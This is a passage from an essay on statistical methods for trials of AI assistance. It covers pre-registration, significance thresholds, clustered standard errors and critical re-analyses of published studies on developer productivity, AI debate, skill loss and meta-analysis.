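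Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of these trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success. That is close to the 57% before registration, which suggests that many of the earlier successes may have come from choosing outcomes after seeing the data.

However, other things also changed when registration began around 2000, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Kaplan and Irvin checked some alternative explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry involvement was common in the later trials, but it should have produced more positive results. They also mention that approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998. Better routine care may also have left less room for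 improvement. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but these data can't show how much.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so selective reporting must account for much of the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would widen the gap.

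Studies of ordinary pre-registration find smaller differences. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two comparisons that mix ordinary pre-registration with registered reports. In one, 64% of pre-registered studies had positive results, compared with 79% of others, and the median effect size was 0.16, compared with 0.36. In the other, 48% of pre-registered studies had positive results, compared with 66% of others, and 72% explained their sample size, compared with 29%.

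Registered reports seem to be at least as good as ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

Brodeur and colleagues provide the best evidence on what a registration needs to contain. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. One of their methods compares the number of results just above the significance threshold with the number just below it. Without p-hacking or selective publication, the two numbers should be similar, so a surplus just above the threshold suggests that at least one of these occurred.

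Of the 314 articles, 83 were pre-registered, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without. Registration by itself made no detectable difference to p-hacking or publication bias, but articles with a plan showed less sign of both, at least around the 5% threshold. This makes sense, since a registration that gives only a title and a rough outcome rules out very little.

The finding has several limitations. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as pre-registered if it was registered before its end date, so some researchers may have registered after they began collecting data. Careful researchers may also be more likely to write plans, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals required plans. They call their own study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted its plan before doing any analysis.

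A detailed plan also helps only if researchers follow it or disclose where they didn't. Brodeur and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues on experiments run through a shared survey programme, whose original questionnaires are on record. About 40% of the published studies left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome. Brodeur and colleagues also cite Ofosu and Posner, who read 195 analysis plans and concluded that the plans were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

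Research on pre-registration has had the same problem. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings replicated at a high rate when researchers used pre-registration, large samples and open methods. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the authors had not pre-registered the analyses behind the paper's main claim, although they had written that they had.

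A team that follows its pre-registered plan could reasonably have planned a different analysis. *Principles and Guidelines* cites Aczel and colleagues (2026), who had independent researchers reanalyse data from published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. In total, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% gave a closely matching estimate. Pre-registration stops a team from choosing among such analyses by their results, but it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the choice. The plan should therefore also list two or three alternative analyses that the team will report whatever the results. For the 100-person trial, the alternatives could be to use a logit link, to adjust for a pre-test score and to exclude suspected AI users.

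Together, the studies support registering a detailed plan, although none of them randomly assigned researchers to pre-register. Registering a plan takes perhaps a few days' work, much of which the team would have to do later anyway.

### Whether to require p < 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects because the field is young, researchers have many choices to make, and early false positives could mislead later work. It relaxes the threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered samples of more than 1,000 per group. It also recommends describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

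A stricter threshold does not correct a standard error that is too small. To reach p = 0.005, an estimate must be 2.81 standard errors from zero. With a design effect of 2.9, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 1.70, so an estimate passes the naive test when it is only 2.81 / 1.70 ≈ 1.65 true standard errors from zero. Chance alone produces such an estimate about 10% of the time, which is 20 times the intended rate. The exception for large samples can be misapplied in a similar way, by counting responses. The rule should count people, and the 100-person trial has only 50 in each arm, although each arm has 1,000 responses.

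With correct standard errors, the stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. A trial with 213 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain at the 0.05 level, but only about 50% at 0.005. The stricter threshold is reasonable for a company that wants to advertise a productivity gain. But in a trial of whether an AI helps novices make a biological weapon, missing a real effect could be far worse than a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.005 would make a dangerous model look safe more often. Researchers should set the threshold according to which error would do more harm, and register it. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its framework improves research.

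### Description instead of hypothesis tests

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reject formal hypothesis tests for this kind of trial. They gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory biology about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

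They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a test to be informative. They recommend recording in detail what people do at each step and where they go wrong. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Unlike a p-value, an observation like this shows how an AI fails novices, and possibly where a safeguard could work.

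They are right that a test is nearly useless with ten people. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it, and an exact test gives p = 0.52. With four successes in total, the result would have been significant only if all four had been in the same group.

The argument from differences between people is less convincing. Randomisation and standard errors calculated from participants are meant to handle such differences, and larger differences are a reason to recruit more people. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. But companies must decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, which requires knowing roughly how much it helps and how uncertain the estimate is. The trial of 153 novices described earlier shows that a larger laboratory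 trial is feasible.

Descriptive studies also benefit from registration. The Los Alamos trial allows at least three definitions of success:

| Definition of success | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The gap is 40 percentage points by the first definition and 20 by the other two. Romero-Severson and colleagues report all three, so readers can compare them. Reporting only the first would double the apparent benefit, even without any hypothesis tests. Researchers whose paper will be mostly descriptive can still pre-register the main measure of success, what observers will record and when experts may step in to help.

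### Whether pre-registration improves theory

Other critics accept that pre-registration makes individual results more reliable, but doubt that this is what research most needs. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that such reforms are necessary but insufficient, because even if every finding in psychology were replicable, the field could still be collecting unrelated results instead of building knowledge.

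This is a serious worry for trials of AI assistance, because the model being tested may be obsolete within a year. We can infer little about the next chatbot from a finding that one chatbot raised scores by 5 points on one quiz, however well the trial was registered. An explanation of why scores rose might stay useful for longer.

Pre-registration can make a theory easier to test, though it can't supply one. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers write down, before collecting data, how they think the AI will help and how it might fail. In the 100-person trial, researchers might predict that people mostly copy the AI's answers. Scores should then rise on questions the AI gets right and fall on those it gets wrong, with a net gain that depends on its error rate. If scores rise on both kinds of question, that explanation is wrong, even if the average gain is as large as the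 researchers predicted.

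## Checking a published study

Readers can usually work out from the paper alone whether clustering threatens its main result, because most papers give the number of participants, the number of responses and a confidence interval or p-value. The check has seven steps.

1. Find out what the researchers randomised and how many of those units there were. If they didn't randomise the comparison in the headline, no standard error can turn it into a causal effect.
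2. Divide the number of responses by the number of participants. With one or two responses each, clustering hardly matters.
3. Look for the cluster variable. It may appear as "standard errors clustered by participant", as a random effect for participants, or as a statement that the researchers averaged each person's answers.
4. Compare the degrees of freedom with the number of participants. In the 100-person trial, a correct *t*-test would appear as t(98) and a naive one as t(1998). Chi-squared and z statistics don't reveal the sample size in this way, but a reader can recalculate them from the published percentages. If the naive formula reproduces the published figure exactly, the researchers almost certainly used it.
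5. Rescale the standard error. Dividing the width of a 95% confidence interval by 3.92 gives the standard error (for percentage changes in time, take logarithms of the ratios first). Multiply it by the square root of a plausible design effect, using the version of the formula that fits the design.
6. Compare the outcome, sample size, exclusions and model with the registration, if there is one.
7. Restate the claim with its population, its tasks and its interval.

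The most serious problem appears at a different step in each of the three studies below, and it is never the standard error.

### METR's trial of 16 developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that they would be almost 40% faster. The 16 developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. Most of those who used AI used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

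The unit of randomisation was the task, with 246 tasks in total, or about 15 per developer. The analysis regressed the logarithm of the time taken on whether AI was allowed and on the developer's own forecast. Its default standard errors, a type called HC3, allow some tasks to be noisier than others but treat all 246 as independent.

That analysis is less naive than it sounds, because each developer worked both with and without AI, which keeps the design effect close to 1 unless the effect of AI varies between developers. Becker and colleagues checked this by clustering standard errors by developer, with and without corrections for few clusters (CR2 and one other), and got similar results. A bootstrap that resampled developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

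They also explain that they considered clustering unnecessary by default because they had randomised tasks and hadn't drawn the developers at random from any population. They add that clustering is appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample. Most readers want to know about developers in general, so they should use the clustered results.

The published interval runs from 2% slower to 39% slower. On the log scale, the standard error is (log 1.39 − log 1.02) / 3.92 ≈ 0.079, and the estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero. With 16 clusters, the threshold for significance is about 2.13 instead of 1.96. If the clustered standard error is also 0.079, the interval becomes roughly 1% to 41% slower, with a p-value of 0.04. An interval 13% wider than the original would include zero, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is moderate.

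The trial provides much stronger evidence that the developers overestimated the benefit of AI than that AI slowed them down. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. That figure is about five standard errors from the measured effect, and no plausible design effect would increase the standard error enough to explain the difference.

The other checks are mostly reassuring. The researchers fixed the tasks before randomising them, so AI couldn't inflate the amount of work by splitting it into smaller pieces. Developers failed to complete seven tasks assigned to no AI and six assigned to AI. They deliberately dropped another 24, mostly because the work proved too hard or was no longer needed, and they said this had nothing to do with AI. About 12% of the tasks had no recorded time for changes after code review. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% when these gaps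 were filled in ways that strongly favoured one condition or the other. Times from screen recordings agreed with self-reported times.

The size of the slowdown depends more on the adjustment for difficulty. A simple ratio of average times gives 34%, because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for a forecast made before randomisation is sound, but the researchers mention no registered plan in the methods section, so a reader can't tell whether they chose that adjustment in advance. They do report several alternative models, all of which show a slowdown.

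The study still supports the narrow claim that experienced developers working on large, familiar projects were probably slower with the AI tools of early 2025, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 40%.

### What happened when METR repeated it

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, again randomising tasks. METR (2026) reported on it in February, with data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

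| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates in the first two rows are about 2.3 standard errors apart if they are independent, which suggests a real change. But METR regards the new data as only very weak evidence of how large the speedup had become, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

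Standard errors cannot account for tasks that never entered the trial. Suppose developers submit 80% of their work, where AI cuts time by 5%, and keep back the other 20%, where AI cuts time by 50%. The average cut across all their work is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, but the trial's estimate would centre on 5% however many developers joined. METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. Some developers also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR does not describe how it calculated the new intervals.

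*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), uses the public data to look for variation in how much AI helped. TFD fitted a mixed model with a random slope for each developer, which is the right kind of model for this design, and found an average speedup of 7%. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is partly luck, and the post gives no intervals. TFD also found a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, against 5% on the rest. TFD discloses having tried several cut-offs and favoured larger differences, so readers can treat this result as a hypothesis to test.

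METR listed several ways to change the design. It could pay more for short, intensive experiments, which should improve compliance, or assign everyone fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold any back. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each developer has AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce selection of tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection of developers and lower statistical power.

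Randomising developers would reduce power by an amount that depends on how much developers differ after the analysis adjusts for their forecasts. With 14 tasks each and an intraclass correlation of 0.20, the design effect would be 3.6 and the standard error would nearly double. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would grow by only about 28%. The lower correlation may be closer to the truth, since Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained very little after accounting for the forecasts, although the newer group is more varied.

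### A 10-point advantage for debate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate between two AIs as a method of oversight. Participants, called judges, decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Judges' final answers were correct in 70.1% of debate sessions and 60.0% of consultancy sessions, a gap of 10 points (p < 0.01).

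There were 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions. Sixty-eight judges did the consultancy sessions, averaging 6.6 each, and 51 of those judges also did the debate sessions, averaging 8.8 each. The claims came from a pool of 121.

The paper doesn't name the test behind the 10-point gap. But for judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, it reports how often a correct first answer became wrong: 8.6% of 232 debate sessions and 22.9% of 227 consultancy sessions, with z = −4.21. Those percentages correspond to 20 and 52 sessions. The textbook test for two independent proportions gives

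(20/232 − 52/227) / √(0.157 × 0.843 × (1/232 + 1/227)) ≈ −4.21,

where 0.157 is the rate for all 459 sessions together. The match shows that this test, at least, treated every session as independent.

The same assumption for the headline result gives a standard error of 3.2 points, so the 10-point gap is 3.2 standard errors from zero. A design effect of about 2.6 would make the gap non-significant. Even if no judge had done both kinds of session, a design effect that large would require an intraclass correlation of about 0.25. Because 51 judges did both, much of the difference between judges cancels out. Clustering by judge is therefore unlikely to make the gap non-significant, although the naive interval of 4 to 16 points may be too narrow.

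The serious weakness is at the first step, because Rahman and colleagues describe no random assignment to debate or consultancy. Every judge did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate sessions therefore had better and more practised judges.

Selection alone probably can't explain the whole gap. If judges' accuracy never changed and each did the same number of sessions, the 17 who were not chosen would have had to average about 30% in the consultancy phase, below the 50% expected from guessing, for the other 51 to average 70%. If those 17 had guessed, the chosen judges would have averaged 63% in consultancy, and the advantage of debate would shrink to about 7 points. Practice could explain some of that remaining advantage.

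Before seeing any arguments, judges were right 63.2% of the time in debates and 61.4% in consultancy, so the chosen judges did not know much more about the claims. Subtracting these starting points leaves an advantage of about 8 points. But the first answers don't measure how well judges question an AI, which is the skill the researchers selected for.

Rahman and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could compare each of the 51 judges with themselves by running a *t*-test on the judges' differences between conditions. That would remove most of the selection bias. Removing the effect of order would require a new experiment in which half the judges start with debate.

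The paper's second claim, that debate helps people with mainstream views most, is weaker. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for judges with sceptical views. The direct test of whether these advantages differ, from a mixed model with a random intercept for each judge, gave p = 0.13. That p-value may be too low, because the model has no random slope for session type. The paper gives no estimate of debate's overall advantage from this model, which would have been more useful than the unnamed test.

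Some of the published p-values can't be right. The text gives p = 0.2 for the sceptical judges' 4.7-point advantage, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The same caption gives p < 0.01 for the 1.3-point overall change in accuracy during consultancy. The paper's table implies that about 85 answers went from right to wrong and 79 from wrong to right, which gives p ≈ 0.6 before allowing for clustering.

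The account of recruitment and methods mentions no registration. It does give the number of people left at each stage of selection, which makes these calculations possible. The study supports the conclusion that selected, practised American judges were roughly 10 points more accurate on COVID-19 claims after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o than a somewhat broader group had been after hearing one adviser who was wrong half the time. It is uncertain how much of that difference came from debate.

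### Working alone after using AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 1,222 people on Prolific. Participants did a series of problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then answered the same three test questions without AI. This design estimates what Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect.

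Liu and colleagues handled the repeated questions correctly by averaging each participant's three test answers and running *t*-tests on the averages. The degrees of freedom are 303, 583 and 166, each two fewer than the number of people analysed.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after using AI | Correct without ever having AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | < 0.001 |
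| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.019 |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.007 |

Accounting for the correlation between a participant's answers mattered even with only three questions each. The published standard deviations in the second experiment imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.4, presumably because people who can multiply fractions usually get all three right. A test that treated the answers as independent would have given p ≈ 0.0015 instead of 0.019.

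In the first experiment, the exclusions left more weak participants in the AI arm than in the control arm. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls (26%) but only six of the 191 people with the AI (3%).

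This could account for nearly all of the 17-point gap. Suppose the excluded people would have averaged 10% on the test questions. Putting them back gives

- controls: (120 × 74 + 43 × 10) / 163 ≈ 57%
- people who had used the AI: (185 × 57 + 6 × 10) / 191 ≈ 56%.

If they would have averaged 30%, the gap would be about 6 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed the second experiment to fix it. They gave everyone three easy problems before any help was available and used these to decide whom to exclude. Exclusion rates were then almost equal, at 11.7% with the AI and 12.9% without. They also gave controls a sidebar of worked examples and later removed it, so that both arms lost a source of help before the test.

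The second experiment is therefore the one to rely on for fractions. Its gap is about 6 points, much smaller than 17, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 12. The reading experiment found a gap of 13 points, with an interval of about 4 to 22.

The evidence on persistence, which the title mentions first, is less consistent. Liu and colleagues measured persistence by how often people skipped a test question. Skip rates were 10% after using AI and 7% without it in the second experiment (p = 0.24), and 8% and 1% in the reading experiment (p = 0.008), which counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Averaging the two differences, weighted by their precision, gives an increase of about 4 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 7. A small effect is likely, though this conclusion depends on combining two different tasks and two slightly different measures.

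Liu and colleagues also divide the AI arm of the second experiment by how people said they had used the AI. Those who mainly asked for answers got 65% of the test questions right, those who asked for hints got 76%, and those who didn't use it got 89%. The researchers say these comparisons are not necessarily causal, and asking for answers may not explain the lower scores. The non-users also beat the controls, who averaged 77%, probably because more capable people chose not to use the AI. Having access to a chatbot they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but those may have been too easy to reveal differences in ability.

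According to the appendix, the first of the three fraction test questions, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems in both experiments. Controls had worked through it themselves minutes earlier, while many people with the AI had copied the answer. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect practice on that question. Reporting results for each test question would show how much.

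The methods sections for the fraction experiments don't mention registration, so a reader can't tell from them whether the researchers chose the exclusion rules and outcomes beforehand. The second experiment partly makes up for this because it repeated the first one's main test on new participants with a better exclusion rule.

In the study, American Prolific participants, who were paid the same whatever they scored, did about 6 percentage points worse on three fraction problems immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI that supplied answers on request. The authors suggest that months of daily use could do profound and lasting harm, but they tested no one even a day later.

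### What naive standard errors do to a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average, usually giving each study a weight of 1 / (standard error)². A study whose reported standard error is too small therefore gets too much weight.

Suppose two trials are the same size as the 100-person trial, and both have an intraclass correlation of 0.10. One finds a gain of 10 points and reports a naive standard error of 2.2 points. The other finds no gain and reports a correct standard error of 3.7 points.

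| | Weight of the first trial | Combined gain | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the published standard errors | 74% | 7.4 points | 1.9 | < 0.001 |
| Using correct standard errors for both | 50% | 5.0 points | 2.6 | 0.05 |

The error shifts the average towards the careless trial and also makes that average look far more certain.

The damage is smaller when true effects differ a lot between studies. A random-effects meta-analysis adds the variance of the true effects to each study's own sampling variance before calculating weights. If true effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, the first trial's weight would be 52% instead of 74%. But the analyst would mistake some of the unreported sampling error for real differences between studies.

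*AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), combines results from experiments on people working with generative AI. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the results, and the system updates itself as new papers appear. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 effects from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

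Those 1,955 effects are also clustered, because they come from 451 experiments, many of which measured several outcomes or compared several AI arms with the same controls. Treating the effects as independent would repeat the naive analysis's mistake of treating each participant's answers as independent. Vaccaro and colleagues avoid this with a three-level model, in which effects vary within experiments and experiments vary from one another. They calculate cluster-robust standard errors with each experiment as a cluster, and use a *t* distribution based on the number of experiments. As a check, they also cluster by paper.

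This also protects the overall interval against bad standard errors in the original papers. The robust formula estimates uncertainty from how much results differ between experiments, just as GEE does with participants, so it works even if a study's stated precision is wrong. The effects also vary so much between experiments that the weights are probably close to equal. The fixed-effect average that Vaccaro and colleagues report as another check has neither protection.

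The greater risk is in the effect sizes. Each is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and the agents record the number of participants, the means and the standard deviations in each condition. Using the number of participants is right, and it keeps naive p-values out of the calculation. But the methods section describes no correction for original studies that ignored clustering, and the standard deviation taken from such a study may be the wrong one. For example, the 5-point gain in the 100-person trial could enter the database as any of three effect sizes, depending on which standard deviation was used.

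| Standard deviation used | Value | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Of participants' average scores | 18 points | 0.27 |
| Of single right-or-wrong responses | 48 points | 0.10 |
| Worked back from the naive standard error and 50 participants per arm | 11 points | 0.46 |

The third row can arise when a paper reports only standard errors. The usual way to convert a standard error to a standard deviation is to multiply it by the square root of the number of participants, but a naive standard error was calculated using the number of responses.

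Vaccaro and colleagues had a second AI model check the figures extracted from 30 papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This shows that the agents copy figures accurately, but not whether a standard deviation measures variation between participants or between individual answers, which may be unclear from the original paper. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting, for each arm, the number of participants and the mean and standard deviation of their average scores, as Liu and colleagues did.
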